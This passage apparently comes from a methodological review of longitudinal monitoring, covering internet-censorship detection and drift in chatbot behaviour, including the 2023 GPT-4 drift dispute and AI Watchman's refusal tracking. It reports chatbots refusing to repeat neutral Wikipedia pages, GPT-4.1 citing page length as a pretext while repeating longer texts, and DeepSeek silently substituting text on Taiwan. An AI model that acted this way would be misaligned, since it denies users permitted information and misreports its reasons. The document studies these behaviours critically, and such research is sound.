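For each website tested in a country, CenDTect builds a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that predicts the result of a measurement. One tree for Turkmenistan predicts a reset connection if the vantage point is in a particular network and belongs to the state telecoms company, and the date is after 18 April 2019. The same tree fits google.com, github.com and many other sites. An analyst can use it to see where the blocking happened, when it began and how it worked.

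To decide whether two sites belong together, CenDTect uses each site's tree to predict the other's results. If $A_{ij}$ is the share of site $j$'s results that site $i$'s tree predicts correctly, the distance between the sites is

$$d(i,j)=1-\max(A_{ij},A_{ji})$$

A standard clustering algorithm then groups sites whose trees predict one another with at least 99.5% accuracy. It looks for groups of about five or more, so it may miss a block aimed at a single site.

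CenDTect separates overlapping blocks by grouping domains in repeated passes. Suppose one provider blocks Google and Twitter, and another blocks Facebook and Twitter. Google's tree wrongly predicts that Twitter is open on the second provider's network, but CenDTect does not count this as an error, so it can group Google with Twitter. It then removes the results that this group explains, runs again, and groups Facebook with Twitter. It stops when no new groups appear.

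CenDTect found 15,360 groups across 192 countries in the web data for 2019 to 2022, and 1,166 groups across 77 countries in five months of DNS data. Not all of these are government actions. For 2022, the researchers reduced 2,590 web groups to 11 by keeping only temporary blocks at major Internet providers where the targets differed from those the provider usually blocked. News reports or OONI's data supported seven of these, and the other four could be discoveries or mistakes.

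To check what CenDTect misses, the researchers collected 114 reported disruptions, mostly from 2019 and 2020. They set aside 76 complete Internet blackouts, which Censored Planet is not built to measure. They searched the raw data by hand for the remaining 38 events and found signs of 12. CenDTect detected all 12, while the bitmap method detected seven. The bitmap method worked poorly in countries such as Venezuela, where constant blocking hid small additions.

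CenDTect missed the other 26 events, which matter more to anyone designing a monitor. In 12 cases, Censored Planet had no measurements at the right time and place, often because the block had lasted only hours. In three, every tested site loaded normally. In 11, the data showed long-standing blocks but no new ones. CenDTect therefore caught every event that was visible in the data, but these were less than a third of the events reported. A better algorithm could not have found the rest from the same measurements.

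Tsai and colleagues list Sri Lanka's social media ban of April 2019 among the events for which the raw data showed nothing new, although the 2020 study reported it as a clear detection in data from the same platform. The later study used a stricter definition of blocking, which may explain the difference. Either way, how researchers process the data years later can affect whether an event shows up in it.

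### Control charts across several platforms

Crowder and colleagues also published a framework in 2024, a simpler one that works on data from different platforms. They applied it to six datasets, including those of OONI, Censored Planet and the anonymity network Tor, for six countries from January 2021 to March 2023. For OONI, they mostly ignored the test results and tracked the number of tests per day, because volunteers test more when they run into blocking.

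Their main tool is the control chart, which factories use to notice when a machine drifts. The researchers take 20 consecutive values without a trend as a baseline and set limits three standard deviations above and below their average. They signal a change when two of three consecutive values fall outside the limits. If values vary independently and follow a normal distribution, a given value exceeds the upper limit with probability 0.00135, so the chance of a false signal is about $3\times0.00135^2$, or five in a million. The framework also signals a change if the Mann-Kendall test finds a trend in at least two of three overlapping windows of ten values.

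The real rate of false signals must be far higher than five in a million, because censorship data are not independent from week to week. In the 2020 study, the blocking that a vantage point recorded was strongly correlated over time (0.93), so one high value was very likely to follow another. The trend test has a similar problem, since two neighbouring windows share nine of their ten values. In practice, signals covered about 20% of the data points in an average dataset.

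The researchers looked for news around the time of each signal of increased censorship, using the top ten English-language articles from a search engine. They found a plausible trigger for all but one. This is weak support, because they searched only around signals, and in countries such as Russia and Iran there is a protest, an arrest or a disaster in almost any fortnight. Running the same search on randomly chosen dates for comparison would have made the result more convincing.

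With the help of OONI's and Tor's data, the framework found 18 of the 38 events that Tsai and colleagues had collected, six more than CenDTect. Nine of the events it missed lasted less than two days, too short for the two-out-of-three rule. Signals from different platforms rarely coincided. For every pair of datasets, less than 20% of the periods flagged in either were flagged in both. Crowder and colleagues conclude that each platform detects different censorship and that researchers should use them all. The overlap would also be low if many of the signals were noise.

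### Where false events come from

Some false events come from poor information about the vantage point. A study of Canada used Censored Planet's data to report blocking of websites related to COVID-19. The country's three largest providers did block such sites, but many of the other networks it listed were tiny. One belonged to the University of Manitoba and another carried 0.01% of Canadian traffic. In Myanmar after the 2021 coup, researchers using OONI's data concluded that providers blocked some requests through DNS and others by IP address. According to Sundara Raman and colleagues, the providers used both methods at once. Some volunteers had used public resolvers such as Google's, which bypassed the DNS block, so their tests recorded only the IP block.

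Websites and their hosting companies also cause false events. Hyperquack relies on a server giving its usual error when asked for a site it does not host. If the server and the site both use Akamai, a large content delivery network, the request times out or gets a redirect. Between January and September 2022, the HTTP test produced about 62 million such responses, more than five times the number of other timeouts, resets and known block pages combined. Earlier analyses had counted such responses as censorship. Ignoring every response from a content delivery network would miss some real censorship, because China's censors sometimes answer requests for blocked sites with addresses that belong to Facebook or Twitter.

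A site may also refuse visitors from a particular country. On 11 April 2021, Censored Planet looked up 75 American government and military domains. In the United States, 98% of the lookups returned a correct address, compared with 36% in China. At least part of the gap arose because name servers on the American side refuse queries from Chinese resolvers. Recording only the failures would not have distinguished these refusals from Chinese censorship.

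Control measurements can expose some of these errors. When Belarus shut down much of its Internet on 9 August 2020, failed connections in Censored Planet's tests rose about a hundredfold. Failures among the control requests, which named harmless sites, rose about tenfold the same day, showing that the disruption went beyond website blocking. Without the controls, the jump could have been mistaken for a huge wave of blocking.

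The measuring system can also change. Crowder and colleagues found that blocking in Türkiye seemed to rise in December 2021 and stay high until April 2022. The number of measurements Censored Planet made there changed at both the start and the end of this period.

Like OONI, Censored Planet can now correct old results when its methods improve. Its analysis software can reprocess 46 months of data, some 65 billion measurements, in less than a day. The software also records how each request failed instead of just marking it as blocked. In Belarus, this revealed a change that a count of blocked requests would not have shown. One provider first blocked the website of Psiphon, a tool for evading censorship, by letting connections time out, and a few weeks later switched to resetting them.

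### Blocking that users noticed first

Automated platforms find only the kinds of blocking they test for. *CensorAlert* (Zohaib, Sheffey and colleagues, 2026) describes two important cases in China that came to light through user reports. In one, complaints on an online forum led researchers to discover that China was blocking fully encrypted protocols, which censorship-evasion tools use to disguise their traffic. In the other, faults that users of such tools reported on the developers' GitHub pages helped identify blocking that applied only in certain regions. A platform could easily miss the first case if it requests a fixed list of websites, and could miss the second if it averages results over a whole country.

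These discoveries depended on an expert happening to read the right complaint. CensorAlert is meant to reduce this reliance on luck. It regularly collects posts from forums, social media and measurement platforms, and a language model translates them and scores them for credibility and impact. Zohaib and colleagues do not report how often its highly rated posts turn out to be right. Two successes are also weak evidence of how many complaints come from broken routers or misconfigured software, so it is better to treat a user's report as a reason to measure than as a finding.

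In mid-April 2020, the operators of a censorship-evasion tool reported that they suspected Turkmenistan was blocking some servers they relied on, including one run by the hosting company Cloudflare. In response, on 17 April, Censored Planet tested 15 addresses from 34 routers in the country, none of which were part of its regular weekly measurements. Every Cloudflare address it tested was blocked from at least 18 of the routers.

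## The 2023 study of ChatGPT's drift and the dispute over what it showed

Before chatbots became popular, companies sold AI services that each did one narrow job, such as recognising a spoken digit or judging whether a review was favourable. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) sent each of twelve datasets to three competing services in spring 2020 and again a year later. Accuracy changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of the 36 combinations of dataset and service. The data and the right answers were the same both times, so the services must have changed. Most of these shifts were between one and three points, but Google's accuracy on one set of spoken digits changed by more than 20 points.

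The researchers argued that accuracy alone is too crude a measure. They preferred the confusion matrix, which records how often a service gives answer $j$ when the right answer is $i$:

$$C_{ij}=\Pr[\text{right answer}=i,\ \text{given answer}=j],\qquad \Delta C=C^{\text{new}}-C^{\text{old}}$$

IBM's speech service lost seven points on another set of digits, and the matrix showed that it now mistook "four" for "five", a major reason for the drop. Every request costs money, so the researchers also designed a sampling method that concentrates on the inputs with the least predictable answers. It needed up to 90% fewer requests than random sampling.

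In *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) extended the work to 63 combinations and found shifts in more than 60% of them between 2020 and 2022. In one case, IBM's accuracy on spoken digits rose by four points in a year, but 20.6% of its answers changed, so the update had evidently broken some answers while fixing others. Similarly, a monitor that tracks only the overall refusal rate could miss a change, because a model can start refusing one group of questions while it stops refusing another.

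### What the 2023 study measured

Three of the researchers behind both papers then studied chatbots. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The first version of the paper, posted in July, tested the models on prime numbers, sensitive questions, computer code and visual puzzles. Later revisions added more tests and rescored some of the old ones. The table gives the main results for GPT-4.

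| Test | Questions | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers only, correct (first version of the paper) | 500 | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Primes and non-primes, correct (revised) | 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Code accepted exactly as the model wrote it | 50 | 52% | 10% |
| Code accepted after removing text around it (revised) | 50 | 52% | 70% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 100 | 21% | 5% |
| Opinion-poll questions answered (revised) | 1,506 | 97.6% | 22.1% |

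Many users already believed that GPT-4 had got worse, and some suspected OpenAI of weakening it to save money, which the company denied. The fall from 97.6% to 2.4% seemed to prove them right. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, some news reports declared that ChatGPT was becoming stupider.

### Prime numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article for the newsletter now called AI as Normal Technology. They pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. Such a test cannot distinguish a model that checks each number from one that always answers "yes".

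Narayanan and Kapoor gave the models 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost everything composite. GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only their default guess had changed.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou revised the paper on 1 August, in what AI as Normal Technology described as a response to the critique. They added 500 random composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. With these included, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's June accuracy is about what a model would score by calling every number composite.

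The added numbers were much easier than the critics' own. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with any factor below 30, so that a model could not succeed by looking at the last digit. About two thirds of all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the revised test. GPT-4 may not have used this shortcut, but its 84% in March doesn't show that it did anything harder.

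The transcripts are mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor had quoted an answer about 19,997 in which the March version listed the possible divisors and asserted that none of them worked, without showing any division. The revised paper includes another March answer about the same number, with a division for each divisor. On 4,323, however, the March version wrote "4323 / 3 = 1441 with a remainder", although there is no remainder. It made the same mistake with 11 and declared the number prime.

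In a more informative test, which the researchers added later, GPT-4 had to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits leads to 1, as with 19, which goes to 82, 68, 100 and 1. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without that request, it rose from 27.0% to 32.0%. The June version was no worse at answering directly, but it gained far less from being asked to reason. Narayanan and Kapoor had also found that the June version often skipped the reasoning on prime numbers. These results don't show whether a differently worded prompt would have restored the reasoning.

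### Code, and the difference between capability and behaviour

The code test used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises that runs each submission automatically. The prompt specified code only, but in June GPT-4 put formatting marks before and after its code, and LeetCode rejected the result. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the test had penalized the newer model for formatting meant to be helpful.

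They also wrote, incorrectly, that the test ignored whether the code was correct; LeetCode accepted only programs that passed its tests. But they were right that formatting had decided the result. A user rescored the programs with the formatting marks removed, and 26 from March and 35 from June worked, according to results quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*. The revised paper reports the same result as 52% and 70%. An improvement of nine problems out of 50 could still be due to chance.

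Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly that capability is different from behaviour. A capability is something a model can do given a suitable prompt, and its behaviour is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Models acquire most of their capabilities in an initial training run that takes months and that companies don't repeat. Companies then regularly adjust the behaviour with cheaper training, called fine-tuning. An update should therefore change behaviour much more often than capability, and the critics thought everything in the study fitted that pattern.

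Some readers replied that customers see only the answers and have no reason to care about hidden abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agreed about the practical effect, since an update might break software built on GPT-4. The distinction between abilities and answers matters mainly for interpreting the results, which show that a program that ran GPT-4's code directly in March could fail in June, but not that GPT-4 had become a worse programmer.

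The distinction hardly matters for refusals, because the person asking gets no answer even if the model could have given one. The critics did not challenge the study's refusal results, which are probably its most solid findings. The researchers labelled every response to the sensitive questions by hand. GPT-4's answers fell from 21 to 5, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance. Its responses also shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because it stopped explaining its refusals. The rise in GPT-3.5's answers from 2 to 8 is weaker evidence because it rests on a difference of six questions.

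GPT-3.5's answers to 27% of the opinion questions changed between the March and June versions. As something close to a control, the researchers also ran each version twice, and the answers differed on 2.8% of questions for March and 7.0% for June. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls these repeat runs the closest published counterpart to its own null test, which compares a model with itself to measure how much difference chance alone produces.

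### What the revision left unsettled

The revised paper offered a new explanation for many of the changes: GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. Some of the evidence for this has the same weakness as the code test. In one exercise, GPT-4 had to answer yes or no inside square brackets, and its success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June version put its answers in brackets but capitalised the first letter, which the scoring counted as a failure.

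Strict formatting requirements could also make the older version look worse. On questions that required several searches of Wikipedia, GPT-4's share of correct answers rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In the paper's example, the March version had found the right answer, but the surrounding software could not read the answer's format.

The authors had never said that GPT-4 was getting worse overall. Zou told Scientific American that this was "very difficult to say, in general", and told Fortune (2023) that the main message was that such drifts happen and need continuous monitoring. Zaharia confirmed to the critics that the paper did not allege deliberate degradation. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) repeated in a talk that October that they saw no evidence of lost capability, only changed responses to certain prompts. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the study in March 2024. The abstract, as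 reproduced in infoDOCKET's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* (2024), still includes the statement that GPT-4 had become less able to follow instructions.

### An openly labelled update

Both sides were discussing two snapshots that OpenAI offered under separate names, gpt-4-0314 for March and gpt-4-0613 for June. The researchers chose which one to query, so they measured the effects of a known update, not a hidden one. To look for a hidden update, they would have had to query the same snapshot or alias repeatedly and check whether its answers changed.

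OpenAI had said much less about how the new version would behave. In July it acknowledged that performance on some tasks might get worse, but a customer could not have learned from this that GPT-4 would now refuse to answer most opinion questions. Willison, in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, doubted that the model had become worse but thought the missing release notes might be "the biggest story here".

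Researchers still lose track of model versions even when providers label them. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, criticised a review of mental-health studies for ignoring the differences between the snapshots that "GPT-4" can refer to. Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), who wrote the review, agreed in *Authors' Reply* that such labels can cover versions that behave differently, and said they had recorded exact identifiers for several studies. Zhang's point is sound, but Zhang supports it with the fall from 84% to 51% on prime numbers without mentioning the dispute over what that fall showed.

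### What later studies did better

An obvious improvement was to measure on more than two dates, as Shangqing Tu and colleagues did for *ChatLog* (2023). They tested ChatGPT repeatedly during 2023 and found that its scores changed in steps, from March to April and again from June to July. Its score on a reading test fell from 58.07% to 48.20% in the first step. They inferred from the timing that OpenAI had probably updated the model. That inference is reasonable for a lasting shift, but less so for their emotion-recognition test, on which ChatGPT's score rose by four points in July and had fallen almost all the way back by September.

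Even a fixed snapshot's performance may vary with the time of day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one GPT-4o snapshot the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The 6,930 scores showed no long-term drift. About 20% of the variation in the three-hourly averages followed daily and weekly cycles, which together could move the average by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. A study that tested on a Monday morning and then on a Saturday night could mistake such a cycle for the effect of an update. The result needs repeating, because it rests on a single problem and the data had no distinct peak at a 24-hour period. The researchers suspect that providers run the model in ways that lower its performance when their servers are busy, but they had no data on server load.

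Other studies address attribution through their choice of model. *The Moving Target* (Fan, 2026) audited twelve versions of open-source chat models, so the version behind each result was known, but its findings do not extend to closed APIs. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5 through an alias twice, two months apart. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. This design can catch a silent change, which the 2023 comparison could not.

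Wiese (2026), in *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge*, a study in the journal *PLOS One*, fixed its methods in advance. It put the same 240 prompts to three models every week for ten weeks, and three people scored the answers for correctness without knowing which model had written them. A changepoint program then looked for lasting shifts. In simplified form, it divides the weekly scores $x_t$ into segments with averages $\bar{x}_k$ and chooses the $m$ breaks that minimise

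$$\sum_k\sum_{t\in k}(x_t-\bar{x}_k)^2+\beta m$$

The penalty $\beta$ stops the method from adding a break for every small fluctuation. One model was stable, one improved, and one got worse, with a break in week 6. Wiese says the study can show that behaviour changed and when, but not why, and calls any explanation of the decline speculative. Wiese recorded the exact identifier and time of every request, but the article does not name the models, so readers cannot compare the week 6 break with the provider's announcements.

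The study is much weaker on refusals. *A Calibrated Instrument* criticises all the earlier drift studies it reviews, including those by Chen, Tu and Kirgis, for omitting their resolution, the smallest change they could detect. Wiese calculated this for correctness, but the refusal rates come from only 40 prompts. The declining model's refusal rate rose from 5% in week 4 to 6% in week 7, a difference of less than one prompt. With 40 prompts each asked once, the rise would have been statistically significant only if the rate had reached about 20%.

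## AI Watchman: repeated measurement of refusals on 421 social issues

AI Watchman sends more than 3,000 prompts in every round; forty would be too few to follow a model's refusal rate over time. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system was built and what it recorded in the summer of 2025. It monitored OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the chat model of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that labels text as violent, sexual or otherwise harmful.

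### From a Wikipedia page to a refusal rate

The researchers took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that an earlier study had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. They searched Wikipedia for each topic, kept up to ten pages and removed irrelevant ones by hand. This left 3,121 pages on 421 topics, which they grouped into 52 categories. They chose Wikipedia because its neutral tone gives a model little reason to refuse other than the subject. They froze each page by its revision number so later edits could not change the test. For DeepSeek, they machine-translated the English pages into Chinese, because Chinese Wikipedia's articles differ from the English ones.

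Each prompt consists of the words "repeat after me:", or their Chinese equivalent, followed by the text of one page. The request is unusual, but the correct response does not change with the news. The moderation endpoint receives only the page text. A round takes about ten days, so the system starts a new one every two weeks, and it checks the moderation endpoint weekly.

The software then looks for refusals. Some are error codes, such as DeepSeek's "Content Exists Risk". To find the others, the researchers read the opening sentences of every response in each model's first round and listed the phrases that marked a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but". Any later response containing a listed phrase counts as a refusal. An article that quoted one of the phrases would also count, but it would count in every round and so would not look like a change.

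GPT-4.1 often refused on the grounds that the page was too long, including in 103 of the 166 refusals in its first round. From 15 August 2025, AI Watchman shortened pages refused for length to their first 19,000 characters and tried again, counting a refusal only if the second attempt also failed. The stated reason isn't reliable. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat the page "Persecution of Uyghurs in China" on grounds of length, but it repeated a longer page in more than 380 cases in the data.

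A public website plots the results as a line for each category and model. Clicking on a line shows every page in the category and the response to it. The site also graphs an imitation of ChatGPT, which counts a page as refused if either the moderation endpoint or the current GPT model rejects it. This is only an approximation. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) at McGill University treats a company's API and its chat window as separate systems. The imitation's refusal rate also falls in August because the researchers switch it from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.

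### What the first rounds found

| System | Average refusal rate | Rate on topics sensitive in China | Pages with inconsistent results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% | 173 |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 62 |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 31.4% | 7 |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% | 3 |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% | 92 |

The last column counts pages that a system refused in some rounds but not in others. DeepSeek hardly varied, refusing between 94 and 98 of 3,774 entries in each of its five complete English rounds. (There are more entries than pages, apparently because a page can belong to several topics.) DeepSeek's refusals often came as error codes, which suggests a filter with fixed rules. The moderation endpoint was almost as steady from June 2025. Most of its 92 inconsistent pages probably come from a comparison with an older version, dated July 2024, which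 flagged only 12 entries.

GPT-4.1 refused in ordinary sentences and was much less consistent, so the same apparent jump in refusals is weaker evidence of a new policy in GPT-4.1 than in DeepSeek. Its average refusal rate of 3.9% is also hard to reconcile with the rates of 3.6%, 4.8% and 5.1% that Dai and colleagues list for the three dated rounds.

Incomplete rounds can produce false changes. On 29 August, DeepSeek's refusal rate in English seemed to rise from 2.5% to 4.7%. That round covered only 1,480 entries, and the number of refusals had fallen from 96 to 69. Most of the missing entries must have been ones that DeepSeek would have repeated.

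GPT-5's low refusal rate matches OpenAI's announcement that the model would refuse less often. This helps validate AI Watchman by showing that it can detect a publicly known change.

### GPT-4.1 and Israel's global image

Dai and colleagues also report two changes that OpenAI had not announced. In one, GPT-4.1 refused 20% of the pages under the topic "Israel Global Image" on 18 August 2025 and 60% on 1 September, while refusal rates for related topics stayed fairly level. Ceasefire negotiations over Gaza were in the news at the time, and the researchers suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to outside pressure.

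These percentages are based on at most ten pages per topic, so the rise was at most from two refused pages to six. If four pages change and each is equally likely to change in either direction, all four will change in the same direction one time in eight. Anyone monitoring 421 topics on a model with 173 inconsistent pages can expect some jumps like this.

The starting percentage is also doubtful, because the 18 August round covered only 2,650 of the 3,774 entries. If it left out some of the pages about Israel, the two percentages describe different sets of pages. Dai and colleagues don't report any repeat tests of these pages, or say how many of the refusals cited length, the reason given in 69.8% of all GPT-4.1's refusals.

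Neither GPT-5 nor the moderation endpoint became stricter about Israel, which also weakens the political explanation. The researchers suggest that OpenAI may test new policies on one model at a time. That is possible, but a company worried about public criticism would more likely start with its newest model. The evidence justifies a closer look at these pages, but it does not show that GPT-4.1 changed, let alone that OpenAI changed it deliberately.

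### Abortion, and one hundred repeats

On 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for the abortion category rose from 0% to 20%, or two of the ten pages. It refused "Medical abortion" and "History of abortion", citing "detailed medical instructions or dosages" and "potentially dangerous procedural details". About a week later, GPT-4.1's rate reached 30%, with refusals for "History of abortion", "Abortion" and "Abortion in the United States".

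Because chance could affect a single answer, the researchers sent four of the prompts another 100 times each, apparently all to GPT-4.1.

| Page | Result in the regular rounds | Explicit refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | never refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (control) | not refused | 0 |

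In the other 12 responses to "Abortion", GPT-4.1 did not repeat the page either, but it did not openly refuse.

The third row shows that a monitor that asks once per round can record a change when the model has stayed the same. A page that the model refuses 75% of the time has a 37.5% chance of getting different results in two rounds. In half of those cases the model answers first and then refuses, which looks like a new restriction. Averaging over a category does not remove the problem. If a category has four such pages and six that the model never refuses, its refusal rate will differ by at least 20 percentage points, the size of GPT-5's rise on abortion, in about one pair of rounds in five.

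Dai and colleagues suggest that pages like "Anti-abortion movements" lie near the boundary between what the system accepts and rejects. The same figures give some support to their view that GPT-4.1 had changed. It had completed at least three rounds without refusing that page. If its refusal rate had been 75% all along, the chance of this would have been $0.25^3$, or less than 2%. Either GPT-4.1 had become more likely to refuse the page, or the repeats differed from the regular rounds, for example by leaving out the second attempt with a shortened text. The researchers concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased, which is reasonable for GPT-4.1, although they had no set of 100 repeats from before the rise to compare with.

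The evidence that GPT-5 changed is much weaker. It consists of two pages that the researchers seem not to have retested on that model. Metaxa and Engler add that GPT-5's rate returned to its earlier level a week later. OpenAI could have introduced a rule and quickly withdrawn it, but two borderline pages would produce the same pattern.

The suggested political cause was a Texas bill, passed on 3 September, that allowed private individuals to sue people who supply abortion medication by post. The timing fits, and the bill was in the national news during the debate, but the researchers looked for an explanation after they had seen the rise, and with 52 categories, some news will usually match one of them. GPT-5's stated reasons were about dangerous medical detail, not the law. If OpenAI had tightened a general rule on medical instructions, refusals should also have risen on pages about other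 drugs and procedures, whereas a change only on the abortion pages would make a political explanation more plausible. AI Watchman's dataset includes pages on health and drug policy, so the researchers could make this comparison, but they do not report it.

Nearly a year later, in August 2026, Metaxa and Engler still used these two cases as their examples from AI Watchman, but they were more cautious about Israel, writing that refusals "may have substantially increased". Repeating every question, as they advised, would have helped with both cases but cost many times as much.

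### When the wording of a refusal changes

AI Watchman had to replace almost all of its list of refusal phrases between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. GPT-5 worded its refusals differently and sometimes returned an error beginning "Invalid prompt", which OpenAI's documentation of error codes did not include. GPT-4.1 had never refused this way. With the old list, the researchers would have missed these errors and overstated how much more permissive GPT-5 was.

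The same problem can arise without a new model. When Cen and colleagues monitored models during the 2024 US election, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first declined to forecast the vote with "It's not possible to accurately predict". After 3 September its typical answer began "I apologize, but I cannot predict". Both are refusals, but counting them with a list of phrases that included "I apologize, but I cannot" but not the earlier wording would have shown a sudden rise in refusals. An edit to the researchers' own code may even have caused the change in wording.

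Alternatively, another language model can judge each response. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) replaced a list of words such as "cannot" and "undefined" with written criteria that a language model helped to apply. A judge can recognise wording that nobody anticipated. However, if the judge is called through an alias, its provider can change the underlying model during the study and create a false trend. A long-running monitor should therefore use a fixed version of the judge and save the original responses.

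In tests for *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused some prompts by returning a refusal code and no text. It never refused when forty digits were written without spaces, but it refused 44% of the time when the same digits had spaces between them. A monitor has to keep the format of its prompts fixed as well as their content, because a change in spacing could look like a change in policy.

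### Refusals that don't look like refusals

The refusal rate in AI Watchman leaves out non-explicit refusals, in which the model fails to repeat the page but never says it is refusing. Sometimes GPT-5 offered a "neutral" summary or a version with passages removed. In other cases it agreed to repeat the text, stopped partway and asked whether it should continue.

DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan show how counting only explicit refusals can distort a trend. In February 2025, the researchers found that DeepSeek refused to repeat Wikipedia's text on Taiwan in English, Chinese, Spanish and French, though not in Russian. In April, it responded to the English request with a different text that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China". A count of explicit refusals would suggest that censorship had loosened, but the user still did not get the requested text and was now less likely to realise that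 anything was missing.

The fall from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 1.2% for GPT-5 is similarly hard to interpret, because OpenAI has been moving from outright refusals towards what it calls safe completions, which give the user a limited answer instead. Some of the fall may reflect this change in how the model withholds text. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, studied models from five companies in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) and likewise warned that the many forms of refusal may confuse users.

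Dai and colleagues developed programs to recognise non-explicit refusals, but left them out of the regular system because the researchers had to check hundreds of responses by hand. Since the model is prompted to copy a text, a simpler method would be to have a program measure how much of the original appears in the response. This would catch summaries, cuts and substitutions in any wording, but would not distinguish a deliberate omission from a technical failure.

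### Hard and soft censorship

Omissions are hard to measure when a monitor uses ordinary questions, because there is no original text to compare with the answer. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) tried to measure them in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They analysed 156,486 responses by 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia. Each prompt was "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures, and they asked about each figure in up to six languages. They call an explicit refusal "hard censorship" and the omission of important facts "soft censorship", without assuming that either is deliberate.

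AI Watchman divides explicit refusals into three types. An error refusal is a moderation error in place of an answer. A canned refusal is a message that appears word for word in response to many different questions. The rest are generated refusals, which a second language model identifies by comparing the response with a Wikipedia summary. About 3.3% of all responses were refusals. Only DeepSeek and Google's Gemini returned moderation errors, while canned messages came mainly from the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT.

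Errors and canned messages probably come from a filter, whereas a generated refusal probably comes from the model's training. A monitor should therefore record the form of each refusal as well as the total number. If a provider moved a restriction from the model to a filter, the refusal rate might stay the same while the form changed, as happened with the blocking of Psiphon in Belarus. Generated refusals can also occur without any restriction, because some are only statements that the model has no information about the person.

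To find omissions, Noels and colleagues had a language model record which crimes, human-rights violations and achievements each response mentioned. They counted it as soft censorship when a model left out an item that at least 80% of the models mentioned. GPT-4o left out such a crime for 9% of the 310 relevant figures born in one group of developed countries. Wenxiaoyan, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, seldom refused questions about Chinese figures but often omitted information about them, so counting only refusals would have made it look unusually open.

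The measure is rough. Wenxiaoyan and two other models with high omission rates also wrote shorter answers, which naturally leave more out. Most of the models that set the standard were Western, so a model trained on different sources could fall short of it without anyone having censored it. In the English responses, the models agreed on a crime for only nine of the 57 figures born in China. A monitor that follows one model over time could use that model's earlier answers as a better standard, because they would show whether it had stopped mentioning something. Noels and colleagues analysed a single set of responses, so they could not test this.

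### The 2024 election study

Cen and colleagues looked for changes without having to define a refusal. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Republican" in front or "Explain your reasoning" at the end, which made 12,606 prompts. They added 32 questions from standard tests of mathematics, medicine and general knowledge as a control. If only the answers about the election shift, the provider may have changed its election safeguards. If both sets of answers shift, a general update is more likely. The control was weak, however, because the researchers asked those 32 questions only once a week.

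They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts have similar numbers. They then measured the distance between the day's embedding $u$ and the average embedding $v$ for the same question over the whole study:

$$d(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. A lasting change in the answers should appear as a step in the daily distances. On 3 September, a clear step appeared for questions about predictions and exit polls but not for questions about how elections work. The distances were also constantly noisy, more so for Gemini 1.0 Pro than for Claude 3 Haiku.

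This method can detect changes that a count of refusals would miss, such as a new tone or a dropped fact. But it compares each answer with the average over the whole study. If a model gave one answer for the first half and another for the second, both would be equally far from that average, and the graph would show no step. The study ran from 23 July to 12 November, so a lasting change around 17 September could have gone unnoticed. Comparing each answer with a baseline from the first few weeks would avoid this problem and let a monitor raise an alarm while the study was still running.

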